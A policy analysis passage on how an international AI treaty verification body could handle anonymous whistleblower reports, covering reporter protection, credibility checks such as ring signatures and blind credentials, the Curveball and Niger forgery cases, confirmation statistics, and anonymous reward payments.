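### Protection, asylum and safe travel

A reporter who stays unidentified doesn't need a court to protect them from retaliation. When the AI Office's tool opened, the Commission said the Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation would not cover reports about the AI Act until August 2, 2026, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Confidentiality was the main safeguard for the first eight months. It still is for people outside the EU, who can use the tool but aren't protected by the directive, according to AIWI.

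Legal protection becomes useful once an employer suspects the reporter, who can then come forward and use the code to show that they made the report. Under the draft treaty, mistreating a reporter would violate the treaty, so the body could act against the state as well as the employer.

Employers can also suspect the wrong person, and it is unclear whether the draft treaty's protections would cover that person. The body could protect all the possible suspects, even without knowing who made the report. It could ask the state to account for everyone at the site who lost their job, went to prison or became unable to travel in the year after an inspection. Staff visits would help, because the body would notice if an employee stopped coming.

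Asylum does require a name, and so do the safe-conduct papers and secure transit promised in Article X of If Anyone Builds It. A travel document usually needs a photo too, and the host country would want proof that the person had made a report. The code could provide that, and their passport would prove who they are.

Once an inspection is called, the accused country has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from the agency or a signatory state may inspect people and vehicles leaving, and the draft treaty doesn't exclude officials from the accused state. A reporter who works at the site and wants to flee should therefore leave before the inspection is called. The body could leave a warning in the mailbox, but anyone else with the code would learn that an inspection was coming. It would be safer to agree on the journey first and call the inspection once the reporter and their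 family had arrived.

### Letting the reporter choose when to give a name

Starting with a coded mailbox lets a reporter decide later whether to give a name, which can't be taken back. Most reporters may never need to give one. If 40 people a year report, one in ten asks for asylum, and the body deletes each name after 90 days, a breach like the UN's in 2021 would expose two or three names, compared with 23 if every reporter gave one. The body could hold even fewer names by passing asylum requests straight to the host country, though that country would then have them.

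A reporter can't always choose when to reveal their identity. Police may arrest them before they have told anybody about the report, and take the device they need to log in. The body would then know only that its question had gone unanswered. The state could charge the reporter with an unrelated crime, and nobody outside would know that the treaty protected them.

A reporter could prepare for arrest by giving the code to a relative, who could then contact the body. Article X covers family members at risk because of a report, so the relative could ask for protection too. But a relative who holds the code is also in danger, and may reveal it under questioning. Alternatively, the reporter could store an encrypted name with the body and leave the key with someone abroad. The body could also promise to act if a reporter missed an agreed login, but people who had only lost their codes would cause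 many false alarms.

Even if the body knew the prisoner's name, it would have to decide whether to use it. A protest to the government would help if the government already knew the prisoner was the reporter. If the government had made the arrest on a guess, the protest would confirm it. The body could avoid this by asking about everyone arrested at the site, which it could do without the name. A stored name would help most in the days between the first sign of danger and an arrest, when someone could still get the reporter out of the country. An outside custodian might be able to hold the name for that purpose (see "Letting someone else hold the identity").

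## Checking whether an unnamed reporter is credible

A coded mailbox lets the verification body question a reporter, but the body still has to decide whether to believe the answers. Investigators who want a name for this purpose usually want it to settle whether the person is an insider, whether the person is honest, and whether the claim is true. A name helps a lot in establishing that the person is an insider, less in judging honesty, and hardly at all in checking the claim itself, such as whether clusters 4 and 5 ran in February.

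### Proving that a reporter is an insider

The simplest substitute for a name is a knowledge test. Baker and colleagues suggest one for catching impostors among the employees a state sends on visits, and the body could send a reporter similar questions through the mailbox. Case officers would pick facts that staff know, that outsiders can't look up and that the body can check from its own visits, such as which entrance closed for repairs in March. General technical questions wouldn't work because a language model can now answer them. With five questions and four plausible answers to each, someone guessing would get them all right about once in 1,000 attempts. The body would have to limit attempts, since a guesser can keep opening new mailboxes. It should also choose questions that all 400 employees could answer, because a correct answer about the cluster control room would show that the reporter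 is one of only 60 people.

A knowledge test shows that the reporter knows what an insider knows, but it doesn't prove that the reporter is an insider, because a foreign intelligence service that had read the developer's email would also pass.

Internal documents are better evidence, and they may also support the claim itself. Psst, a reporting platform for AI workers, encourages people to send emails, test results and meeting notes so that a case doesn't rest on their word alone, according to Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*. Many mail servers digitally sign outgoing messages, which would let the body check that an email came from the developer's system and hasn't been altered since. But the check needs the message's technical header, which usually includes the recipient's address and so could identify the reporter. Any internal document can also help identify whoever sent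 it, because a limited number of people have seen it. Reality Winner was one of only six people who had printed the report she leaked.

Cryptography can prove employment without narrowing the pool this way. One method, the ring signature, dates from 2001, and its inventors had a government leaker in mind. In this method, each person has a private key, which is a long secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see.

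1. Each of the 400 employees gets a private key, and the body holds a list of the 400 public keys.
2. The reporter's software takes the report and the list. It picks random numbers for the other 399 people and runs them through a chain of calculations, with one link for each public key.
3. The chain has to end on the number it started with, so that it forms a ring. Anyone can calculate a link forwards, but making the ends meet means running one link backwards, and that takes the private key for that link. The reporter uses their own.
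4. The body receives the report and the finished ring, and recalculates every link. If the ring closes, someone with one of the 400 private keys signed exactly this text. All the links look alike, so the body can't tell whose key it was.

The other 399 employees don't have to agree or even know. The reporter could also sign with a smaller ring, such as the 60 people who can see the cluster records. That would prove more than a ring of all staff, and in this example it wouldn't narrow down who the reporter is any further, because the claim already points to those 60. But the reporter would have to know exactly who they are.

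The proof is only as reliable as the list of keys. If the state issues them, it can add invented employees, keep copies of everyone's private key and sign false reports itself. The body could avoid this by handing out keys on a small card to everyone who comes on a staff visit. The reporter would still have to sign on an unmonitored device, and an employer could demand that staff hand over their cards.

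With an anonymous credential, the body checks the person once and can't recognize them afterwards. A simple version uses a blind signature, which works like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper.

1. During a staff visit, the visitor's device makes up a random serial number and scrambles it in a way that only the device can undo. This is the envelope.
2. A guard checks the visitor's badge. The body's machine then signs the scrambled number without learning the real one.
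3. The device unscrambles the number. The signature is still valid, just as a signature on the envelope would have copied through to the paper inside.
4. Months later the reporter sends the number and its signature along with a report. The body recognizes its own signature, so it knows that someone with a valid badge received it. It never saw the number before and can't match it to a visit.

The body has to give a credential to every visitor, because if only three people asked for one, a report made with it would point to those three. It also has to use the same signing key for everyone, since a separate key for each visitor would identify them. The method assumes that nobody sells or loses a credential. An engineer who has since resigned can still use it, which is an advantage over a ring drawn from the current staff list.

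Neither method helps the builders and guards of a hidden data center, because the state would never put them on a list. They would have to rely on knowledge tests, documents and photographs. Reports typed in a booth at the body's secured building don't need cryptography, because security staff check people's badges before they can reach the booth.

### What a name reveals about honesty

Knowing a reporter's name lets investigators look into their past and motives, and makes it possible to punish them for lying. This helps only if someone actually does these things. In the best-known case where nobody did, the accusation was about forbidden weapons.

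In November 1999 an Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan arrived in Munich, asked for asylum and told Germany's foreign intelligence service about biological weapons plants. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. US defense intelligence passed on almost 100 of his reports, most of them about factories mounted on vehicles. He became the main source for the biological weapons section of US Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq (Prados, 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no such factories. CBS News described Alwan, who had claimed to be a talented chemical engineer, as a liar, a thief and a poor student.

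German intelligence knew who Curveball was and questioned him directly, though by early 2001 it was calling him "out of control" and could not find him. The Americans who relied on his reports could not question him. Only one American official had met him before the war, and that official worried that he might be an alcoholic and wasn't sure he was who he said he was. The German service refused to certify his information or let the CIA see the original transcripts. Officials still dispute who in the CIA knew about these doubts. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said he had warned his superiors, but the director and deputy director denied it.

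Some of the error may have arisen after Alwan spoke. Five senior German intelligence officials said he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. Those officials had an interest in blaming Washington, but a verification body should still take the risk of distortion seriously, because reports would pass from a case officer to an analyst to a council of governments, and each might leave out a qualifier such as "probably".

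Satellite images could also be used to check Curveball's claim. They showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. American analysts speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them, and they kept believing him.

Alwan's case also gives some support for holding names, because anyone who had looked into his record would have learned what CBS learned. But a verification body could rarely make such inquiries, because the accused state controls the reporter's personnel file and police record. That state would have a strong reason to make an informant look unreliable, and it would learn from a request for the file whom the body was asking about.

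Alwan also had a motive to lie, since he wanted to stay in Germany. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It gives reporters a similar motive by offering them asylum, but only people who give their names can claim it. An unnamed reporter gains less from lying but also risks less, because nobody can prosecute or dismiss them for it.

The body can test an unnamed reporter's honesty by including a few questions whose answers it already knows, asking how the reporter learned each fact, and asking again some weeks later (see "Contacting a reporter again without knowing the name"). If a reporter keeps using one code, the body can also check their record. Two accurate reports under that code are better grounds for trusting the next one than a stranger's name would be. These methods work less well on sincere mistakes, such as an engineer mistaking a test of the cooling system for a training run,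 but knowing the engineer's name wouldn't help with those either.

### Checking the claim

The body doesn't need to trust a reporter whose claim it can check. The IAEA, which monitors nuclear material, works mostly this way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the IAEA uses to judge each state about once a year. The first is what the state itself reports, such as an itemized list of the nuclear material at each plant. The second is what inspectors measure and see. The third is everything else, including news, scientific papers, satellite pictures and what other states choose to pass on. Krawec thinks the system works because the IAEA compares the streams, so a state that falsifies one would have to make the other two match.

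A verification body could sort the evidence on clusters 4 and 5 in the same way. The state's reports would be the declaration that leaves the clusters out and the maintenance logs it produced later. For the body's own measurements, Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the units that supply power to the servers. If the two clusters held 20,000 chips drawing one kilowatt each, they would use about 13 million kilowatt-hours running throughout February, and clusters under repair would use a small fraction of that. Outside information could include shipping records or another state's satellite images. The reporter would then need to tell inspectors which meters to read and for which month, and an unnamed reporter can do that as well as a named one.

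Other employees can test a reporter's claim without knowing that anyone has made it. In the procedure Baker and colleagues describe, the state loads its declarations onto a computer, and an employee reads the parts that concern their own work. One representative of the state and one of the body supervise, but neither can see the screen or keyboard, which makes it harder for the state to intimidate the employee. The body also takes a digital fingerprint of the files to check that they match the declarations the state gave it.

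Alternatively, the body could ask employees for a figure without showing them the declaration, then compare their answers with it. This is a harder test, because employees can't pass it just by agreeing. If several people who work with the clusters gave chip counts that didn't match the declaration, their answers would support the unnamed report, and the body wouldn't need to record their names. A state could still coach its staff, but it would have to coach everyone who might know the real count.

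Investigators can also show that a document is false without knowing who made it. Before the Iraq war, several governments gave the IAEA papers about an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the United States received its copies from a foreign government that it didn't name, then gave them to the IAEA in February 2003 and expressed concern about their veracity. On March 7, the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic.

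The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* explains how the agency reached this conclusion. Its staff asked the governments of Iraq and Niger about the alleged sale, and both denied it. The staff then compared the layout, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of genuine letters from several offices of Niger's government, and outside experts agreed with the result. Unnamed officials told CNN (2003) that the president's signature on one paper looked childlike. Another paper was dated October 2000 but had the letterhead of a military government from the 1980s and the signature of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier.

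The Niger forgery was easy to detect because the forger made obvious mistakes and Niger supplied real letters for comparison. A body examining a leaked memo from an AI developer would also need genuine memos, and would have to get them from the accused developer. A forger with one real memo and a language model would be unlikely to use the wrong letterhead. The body would also have to be careful about showing the memo to anyone at the company, since a genuine one could identify the person who leaked it. Exposing a forgery doesn't prove that the underlying allegation is false. The IAEA called the specific Niger allegations unfounded and said it would follow up any further evidence.

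### How often investigators confirm unnamed reports

The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to employers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. Morrison (2026) points out in *Benchmarking* that the sample includes only customers with at least ten reports that year. At the median organization, investigators fully or partly confirmed 50% of the reports from people who gave their names and 34% of the anonymous ones. The gap was about the same in the two previous years.

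A 50% rate means odds of one to one, and 34% means odds of about one to two. So a report with a name has roughly twice the odds of confirmation. Several things besides honesty could explain this:

| Type of report | Anonymous | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sent through a website | 71% | 39% |
| Phoned in to a hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Made another way, mostly in person | 3% | 60% |
| About data privacy | 8% | 74% |
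| About discrimination | 40% | 32% |

Named reports may be confirmed more often partly because almost everyone who reports in person gives a name, and a manager who hears a report in person can ask questions on the spot. Web reports are more often anonymous than phone reports, yet investigators confirm more of them. People also seem to withhold their names more often when reporting something hard to prove, such as discrimination, than when reporting a lost laptop full of customer data.

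Other features of the data make anonymous reports look better than they are. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which probably happens more often when they can't reach the reporter. At the median organization, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after reporting. If a fifth of the anonymous reports ended for lack of information and none of the named ones did, the 34% figure would fall to 27%. NAVEX also notes that investigations of named reports are generally shorter, which suggests that they are easier.

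Confirmation rates vary much more between organizations than between the two kinds of report. Even without the highest and lowest tenth of organizations, overall rates range from 8% to 83%. Some of this variation is chance, because an organization with ten reports can easily have an unusual year, but some is probably due to the quality of the investigators.

Most of these reports are workplace complaints, which employers investigate themselves. NAVEX's "global trade" category is probably the closest to AI chip smuggling. It makes up less than 0.1% of reports, and its confirmation rate fell from 76% in 2022 to 22% in 2023 and then rose to 60% in 2024, so it is a poor basis for prediction. The data do show that organizations confirm about a third of the anonymous reports that they investigate and can settle. Nobody has a comparable figure for reports that a government has broken a treaty.

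### From a report to a probability

An example shows how much a name would add once the body has checked the claim. Suppose that before any report arrives, the body thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a given developer is breaking the agreement. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the violation is real than if it isn't. Assume that an unnamed report multiplies the odds by 3, an unnamed report with proof of employment by 8, and a named report by 10.

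The body then finds an independent discrepancy, such as unexplained power use in February. If half of all violators leave a discrepancy like this and a tenth of innocent developers have one by accident, the discrepancy is five times as likely when the violation is real, so it multiplies the odds of a violation by 5.

| Report | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a violation after the report | Chance after the discrepancy as well |
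|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | 3 | 14% | 44% |
| Unnamed, with proof of employment | 8 | 30% | 68% |
| Named | 10 | 34% | 72% |

For the unnamed report, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19 and then to 15:19, a probability of 44%. Proof of employment adds 24 percentage points, and a name adds only four more. The name adds so little because the example assumes it is mainly useful for showing that the reporter is an insider, which the proof of employment has already shown.

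The figures are guesses, so it matters how the result changes when one of them is wrong.

| Change to one assumption | Unnamed | With proof of employment | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 68% | 72% |
| Starting chance 1% | 13% | 29% | 34% |
| Starting chance 20% | 79% | 91% | 93% |
| Discrepancy multiplies the odds by 2 | 24% | 46% | 51% |
| Discrepancy multiplies the odds by 20 | 76% | 89% | 91% |
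| Name multiplies the odds by 30 | 44% | 68% | 89% |
| Body looks for a discrepancy and finds none | 8% | 19% | 23% |

The starting chance and the strength of the discrepancy affect the result much more than a name does. A name is valuable only in the row where it multiplies the odds by 30, and for that the body would have to know the reporter well, perhaps as a senior scientist with an excellent reputation. The NAVEX data suggest a much smaller effect. If a name only doubled the odds compared with an anonymous report, a named report would multiply them by 6 and reach 61%, so a credential could add at most 17 points to the 44%.

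The last row is the most worrying for the body because it describes a careful violator who leaves no trace in the data. The body would then have only a person's word, and even if that person were a named insider, the chance of a violation would be below one in four.

### Planted reports

A rival state could send false reports to get inspectors into a competitor's data centers or to damage its reputation. Requiring proof of employment would make this harder, since the rival would need a real employee or a stolen credential, but a capable intelligence service could obtain either. Asking for names would not stop false reports, because a recruited employee could file one under their real name.

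The rival could do more damage by building its report around a real discrepancy. Suppose its satellites picked up heat from clusters 4 and 5 in February, when the developer was only testing its cooling. The rival writes a fake insider report that matches the heat readings, and the body, which finds the same discrepancy, counts both as evidence. The report adds no evidence, so the correct figure is 21%, from the discrepancy alone. The body can reduce this risk by never revealing which discrepancies it has noticed, and by asking the reporter for details that nobody could observe from outside the building.

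Under the draft treaty, a rival government can request a challenge inspection in its own name. Planting a whistleblower report would only hide that government's role in the accusation and make it look as though an insider supported it.

The accused state also has a motive to plant reports. It could use up the year's 20 challenge inspections on clean sites, and repeated empty inspections would lead everyone to ignore the channel. Neither names nor credentials protect against this, because the state can order real employees to lie. The best defense is to check each claim remotely before using an inspection on it. In the example, the agency would find about three violations if it used all 20 inspections on unnamed reports that nobody had checked. It would find about nine if an independent discrepancy supported each report, and nearly 14 if the reporters had also proved their employment. Knowing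 their names as well would add about one more.

### One person posing as several

One malicious reporter could open three mailboxes and send three versions of the same story. If the body treated these reports as coming from independent witnesses, it would multiply the odds by 3 three times. Together with the discrepancy, that would bring it to 88% when the evidence supported only 44%.

The body could compare the writing styles of unnamed reports to see whether they come from the same person, but this would create new identity data and use the tools that reporters have most reason to fear. It is safer to count unnamed reports about one site as one, unless together they contain details that a single person was unlikely to know. For example, a guard's account of night deliveries and an accountant's copy of an invoice probably come from two people.

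Some ring signatures can solve this problem with a tag that the software calculates from the private key. Two reports signed with the same key carry the same tag, so the body sees that one person wrote both. But anyone who has the private key can recalculate its tag. A government that stole the reports could find the author in seconds if it had also collected its employees' cards, or had issued the keys and kept copies.

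Blind credentials are a better choice here. The body would issue one to each visitor in each round of visits and treat reports with the same serial number as coming from one person. The state couldn't recalculate the number from anything it held, and the reporter could delete it after use and then rely on the mailbox code. Someone who collected a credential in every round could still pose as a new witness each time, unless the body counted credentials from only one round for each case.

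### The accused state's claim to answer its accuser

An accused government would object that it can't defend itself against someone it can't question. Its employees could face prosecution at home based on the body's findings, and defendants in many countries have a right to confront the witnesses against them.

The objection is weak at the stage when the body is deciding whether to inspect. An inspection is a way to test the claim, and the draft treaty lets the agency call one without proving anything first. The state can also answer the claim without knowing who made it. Iraq didn't need to know who had forged the papers to respond to the uranium allegation in 2003. It gave an account of its dealings with Niger, including a visit by an Iraqi official in February 1999 that it thought might have started the rumor. A developer accused over clusters 4 and 5 could likewise produce its power records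 and open the building.

The objection is much stronger when an inspection finds nothing and the only evidence is one person's account of what the deputy director said on March 3. The body could adopt a rule never to declare a violation on unnamed testimony alone. Some true allegations would then go unproven, mostly those about orders and intentions. In those cases the body could ask whether the reporter would testify under their own name, perhaps after reaching another country, or it could rely on an intermediary who knows the reporter and can vouch for them (see "Letting someone else hold the identity").

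### Convincing the Executive Council

The draft treaty requires credible information and a majority of the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, but it doesn't define "credible". The word misled people in the Curveball case, when an American intelligence estimate of October 2002 called him credible. It apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it as a judgment about the man. Staff writing for the Council could avoid this by stating separately whether the reporter had proved they were an insider, what the body knew about their honesty, and which parts of the claim it had checked.

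How high the probability must be depends on how Council members weigh the harm of a fruitless inspection against the benefit of catching a real violation. If they think the benefit is four times the harm, they should approve any inspection with a better than 20% chance of finding a violation. In the example, an unnamed report alone would fail at 14%, but it would pass with either proof of employment or a discrepancy. Members who want a violation to be more likely than not would reject the unnamed report even with a discrepancy, at 44%, but accept it if the reporter also proved their employment. The step from 68% to 72% would not decide many votes at any realistic threshold.

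A member that is friendly to the accused state, or afraid of being inspected next, could use the lack of a name as an excuse to vote against an inspection, and Developments Today notes that companies can easily dismiss anonymous claims. Holding the name wouldn't solve this, because the staff could never show it to the Council, where the accused state or its allies may have seats. The staff could only say that they knew who the reporter was and believed them, and members would have to take their word for it. With a ring signature, any member could recalculate the ring and confirm that one of the 400 employees had signed the report. The accused state would learn this too, and might start questioning all 400, so the staff should withhold the signature unless a vote depended on it.

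## Paying rewards to unnamed reporters

Premise 4 of the argument for holding no names also requires that the verification body can pay reporters without holding their names. Paying rewards is harder to do anonymously than asking follow-up questions or checking credibility, because a payment has to reach a particular person and banks record who received it.

### Why a treaty body might pay

Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, although money was a motive in only 27% of the cases they studied. Just four of their 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low share doesn't show that rewards are ineffective. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. They also cite an economic model in which the best reward rises with what the wrongdoer gains and what the whistleblower loses.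 Both could be very large in AI. As an example of the pay at stake, they mention a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

In 2025, US lawmakers also introduced bills in both houses of Congress that would pay people, including non-US citizens, for reporting illegal exports of technology such as AI chips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). The bills copy the program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects.

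A verification body might collect no fines from which to pay rewards. States that broke an AI agreement would more likely face further inspections, trade sanctions or an order to shut down chips, none of which brings in money. The body would need a fund that its members pay into. If inspectors confirmed four of the 40 reports a year assumed earlier, and each confirmed report earned $500,000, the fund would cost $2 million a year. Members should pay in advance, since an accused state could otherwise withhold its share.

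The $500,000 is an assumption, but a simple calculation can produce it. Suppose an engineer sees a 10% chance of being exposed and losing $2.5 million in earnings, and a 50% chance that inspectors confirm the report, which is when the reward is paid. The expected loss is $250,000, so the reward has to be at least $500,000 for the engineer to break even, though no sum would compensate many people for prison. If giving a name raised the chance of exposure to 12%, the break-even reward would be $600,000. A body that collects names may therefore have to pay more for the same reports.

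A fund would also be steadier than a share of penalties. SEC awards fell from about $600 million in fiscal 2023 to about $60 million in 2025, then rose to about $158 million in 2026, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved the SEC's staff a lot of time but got nothing in 2025 because the SEC had not collected any money in the case.

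Reporters can wait a long time for payment under any system. The SEC assesses claims only after all appeals in a case have ended. Processing delays average more than two years at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator with a similar program, according to a summary of its proposal to shorten them, *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026). A verification body might also need years to confirm a hidden violation, so it needs a way to match a reporter to their report long after it was made.

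### When the SEC learns the name

The SEC accepts anonymous reports, but only through a lawyer if the reporter wants to be eligible for a reward. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. The reporter fills in a form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to a lawyer.
2. The lawyer checks the reporter's identity, reviews the form and sends the information to the SEC without the reporter's name. The lawyer keeps the signed form.
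3. If the SEC suspects that the reporter knowingly lied, it can demand the signed form, and the lawyer must hand it over within seven days. The reporter has to consent to this in advance and can't withdraw the consent.
4. If the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website. The reporter has 90 days to file a claim, and must give their name on the claim form.
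5. SEC staff decide whether the reporter qualifies, verify the reporter's identity and pay between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

The SEC therefore learns the reporter's name when they claim a reward, before it decides whether to pay. A reporter who never claims can stay unnamed permanently, unless the SEC demands the form. When it proposed the rules, the SEC explained that it had designed the lawyer's role to deter false reports (SEC, 2010).

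Reporters who claim an award can therefore give up their anonymity and receive no money. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. Many of the 275 had probably given their names from the start, and some had no real connection to the case, but any who had been anonymous would have revealed their names to make the claim.

Once the SEC has a reporter's name, its confidentiality rule, as published by FindLaw, lets it share the name with the US Justice Department, state regulators and foreign authorities if it thinks this necessary. It can also disclose the name to a defendant when a court case requires it. The law that binds the SEC to confidentiality doesn't bind foreign authorities, so the SEC decides what assurances to ask of them. A verification body with the same powers could give a reporter's name to the government the reporter accused.

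The lawyer's role would also be difficult to copy in a country that watches its AI engineers closely, because a local lawyer could face the same pressure as the engineer. A lawyer abroad would be safer but harder to reach (see "Letting someone else hold the identity").

### How Crime Stoppers pays cash against a code

Crime Stoppers programs pay people whom nobody ever identifies. Their procedures vary slightly, but Crime Stoppers USA's *Crime Stoppers Bank Procedures* and the City of Greensboro's *Crime Stoppers* page describe roughly the same steps:

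1. The tipster calls or writes and gets a code number. The program has no way to call back, so the tipster has to make contact again later.
2. If the tip leads to an arrest, a board of civilians sets the reward from a written report on the case.
3. The tipster makes contact again and gets a second number, plus the place and time for collecting the money.
4. The program gives the bank an envelope containing a check made out to the code and a letter authorizing payment.
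5. The tipster drives to the teller window farthest from the building and sends over a note with both numbers and the amount. The teller compares it with the letter, cashes the check and hands over the money and the note.
6. The teller initials and dates the letter. Unclaimed checks go back to the program.

The bank teller sees the tipster's face and car but doesn't know what the tip was about, and the program's staff, who do know, never see the tipster. Under the bank's instructions, its staff must not try to identify anyone, so that none of them has to testify in court. This precaution is sensible because a court can occasionally order a program to disclose an informant's identity, as the Office of the Texas Governor's *Tip Taking* training slides warn.

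The SEC won't pay an anonymous reporter who refuses to give their name, whereas a Crime Stoppers tipster forfeits the reward if their anonymity is not maintained, according to Crime Stoppers USA.

The method suits small amounts. The bank procedure uses $400 as its example, and the chairman of a program in Trenton told New Jersey 101.5's *When crime pays* that a $1,000 reward is usually for a very violent offense such as murder. The average SEC award in fiscal 2026 was about $2.4 million. Even $500,000 in $100 bills weighs five kilograms, and few people could spend or deposit it without attracting attention. Houston's Crime Stoppers program tells tipsters that they don't have to report the money to anyone, but tax offices and banks would take more interest in half a million dollars.

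Picking up a reward can expose the tipster. Messages in the P3 leak included instructions for collecting rewards, and anyone who read them before the pickup could have watched the bank. A government trying to find one reporter would have enough people to do that.

### Proving a claim with a secret

A verification body could replace the code number with a "claim secret" created on the reporter's device. The device picks 12 random words from a list of 2,048 and sends their hash with the report, and the reporter keeps the words. After confirming the violation, the body invites claims and checks each claimant's words against the hash, as the mailbox does with its login codes.

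There are about 5 × 10³⁹ ways to choose the words. The graphics card that could try every 16-digit mailbox code in 12 days would need about 10²² years to try them all, so thieves couldn't work out the words from a stolen hash. Unlike the mailbox code, the words aren't seen by the server until the reporter claims the reward, so an intruder who had collected mailbox codes for three years still couldn't claim one.

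In this simple version, a dishonest clerk or an intruder could read the words once the reporter sends them and claim the money first. A digital signature prevents this. The device turns the words into a private key and a matching public key, and the reporter submits the public key instead of the hash. To claim the money, the reporter writes "pay this account for this report" and signs the message with the private key. Anyone who intercepts the message can read the account number but can't change it without invalidating the signature.

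A dishonest employee could also wait until a report had succeeded and replace its stored key with their own. To prevent this, the body could hash its whole list of keys every month and give the hash to an outside auditor. If anyone later changed even one key, the list's hash would no longer match the auditor's.

The claim secret lets the body match a claimant to a report, even years later and after it has destroyed the original text. But it shows only that the claimant has the secret, which they might have stolen, found in a search or bought. A reporter in danger might want to sell it at a discount to someone abroad, who would then collect the reward under their own name. The accused government could exploit this by posing as a buyer and arresting whoever replied.

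A secret also doesn't give a bank the information it needs about its customer. To prevent money laundering, banks in most countries must identify their customers, check them against sanctions lists and ask where large sums came from. The reporter may also owe tax on the reward. In the accused country, an honest answer to the bank or the tax office would go to the government that the reporter informed on.

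### One reward from report to payment

Suppose the reporter who told the body about clusters 4 and 5 includes a public key with the report. Three years later, the body confirms the violation and pays $500,000 by bank transfer.

| When | What happens | Identity data that exists | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Reporter sends the report and a public key | Text of the report | Body |
| | | The 12 words | Reporter |
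| First months | Reporter answers questions through the mailbox | Answers, and login dates if the server stores them | Body |
| Year 3 | Inspectors confirm the violation, and the body invites claims | An extract of the report, if the body has destroyed the original | Body |
| Within the next few months | Reporter signs a claim | Account number and time of the claim | Body |
| After approval | Payment office and banks check the recipient | Name, passport, account, amount and date | Body, its bank and the reporter's bank |
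| The following years | Reporter spends the money and pays tax | Bank statements and tax returns | Reporter's bank and tax office |

For three years the body holds only the content of the report and perhaps some technical traces. In the last few months, the claim and the payment create direct identifiers, and several organizations get copies of them. The body can delete its own records but not the banks'.

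Inviting claims only when an insider had helped would also reveal to the accused state that there was an insider. The SEC generally posts a notice for every case with penalties above the threshold, whether or not anyone sent a tip. A verification body should likewise invite claims after every confirmed violation.

### How a payment identifies a reporter

A government that knows a reward's size and date can search for the payment. In the example, 60 people could see the cluster records. If the state can read those people's bank records, it can identify the reporter from one unexplained $500,000 deposit without breaking into the verification body. The payment can also confirm a suspicion that the state could not have proved from the report's text.

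The body should therefore avoid publishing individual awards. The SEC's annual reports describe some awards without naming the recipients, including one of about $2 million to a person whose information prompted an investigation into a possible investment fraud. Publishing a yearly total would be safer, but in a year with only one award, the total would reveal its amount. The body could publish five-year totals instead.

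Monthly payments would make each deposit less noticeable but create dozens of records instead of one. Paying in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin would avoid the reporter's bank at first, but anyone can read Bitcoin's record of transactions, and most exchanges ask for identification when a customer changes a large sum into ordinary money. The safest arrangement is for the reporter to leave the country before claiming the reward and to use an account that the accused government can't see. Even then, a relative at home who suddenly paid off a mortgage could attract attention.

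### False reports

Rewards could tempt people to invent violations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the body can confirm the allegation independently. In the example, the meter readings for clusters 4 and 5 would be enough to confirm the report. Beri and Baker add that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed, because companies have less reason to obey the rules if they expect punishment either way.

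The SEC's experience suggests that sorting reports is a bigger problem than paying for false ones. It received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. A verification body that doesn't know who its reporters are can't bar anyone. It could instead require each report eligible for a reward to include an anonymous credential from a staff visit. This would limit the number of attempts, but it would exclude the people who build and guard a hidden site.

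Language models make it easy to write a plausible report. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that whistleblower lawyers say AI is leading to a surge of tips. But the SEC received about 26,000 tips in fiscal 2026, slightly fewer than the year before.

Independent confirmation doesn't stop people from staging a real violation. Beri and Baker warn that if a reward exceeds the penalty, an employer and an employee could break the law together, report it and share the profit. The danger is greater for a treaty body that collects no penalty. A small company could leave a few hundred chips off its declaration, have an engineer report them and take half of the $500,000 reward. The body could reduce the temptation by paying only for serious violations, where the sanctions and damage to the company's or state's reputation would far outweigh the reward.

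A verification body that doesn't know who a reporter is can't easily deny a reward to someone responsible for the violation. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The verification body might unknowingly pay the deputy director who ordered the deception. States may accept that risk, since a deputy director would be an excellent source.

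### Auditing payments to unknown people

Governments would fund the rewards and would want to know where the money went. The main danger is theft by the body's own staff. For example, an analyst who noticed suspicious heat at an undeclared site could file an unsigned report before telling anyone, attach a public key for claiming the reward, and collect $500,000 when inspectors confirmed the violation. Paying only for confirmed reports would not prevent this, because the report would be true.

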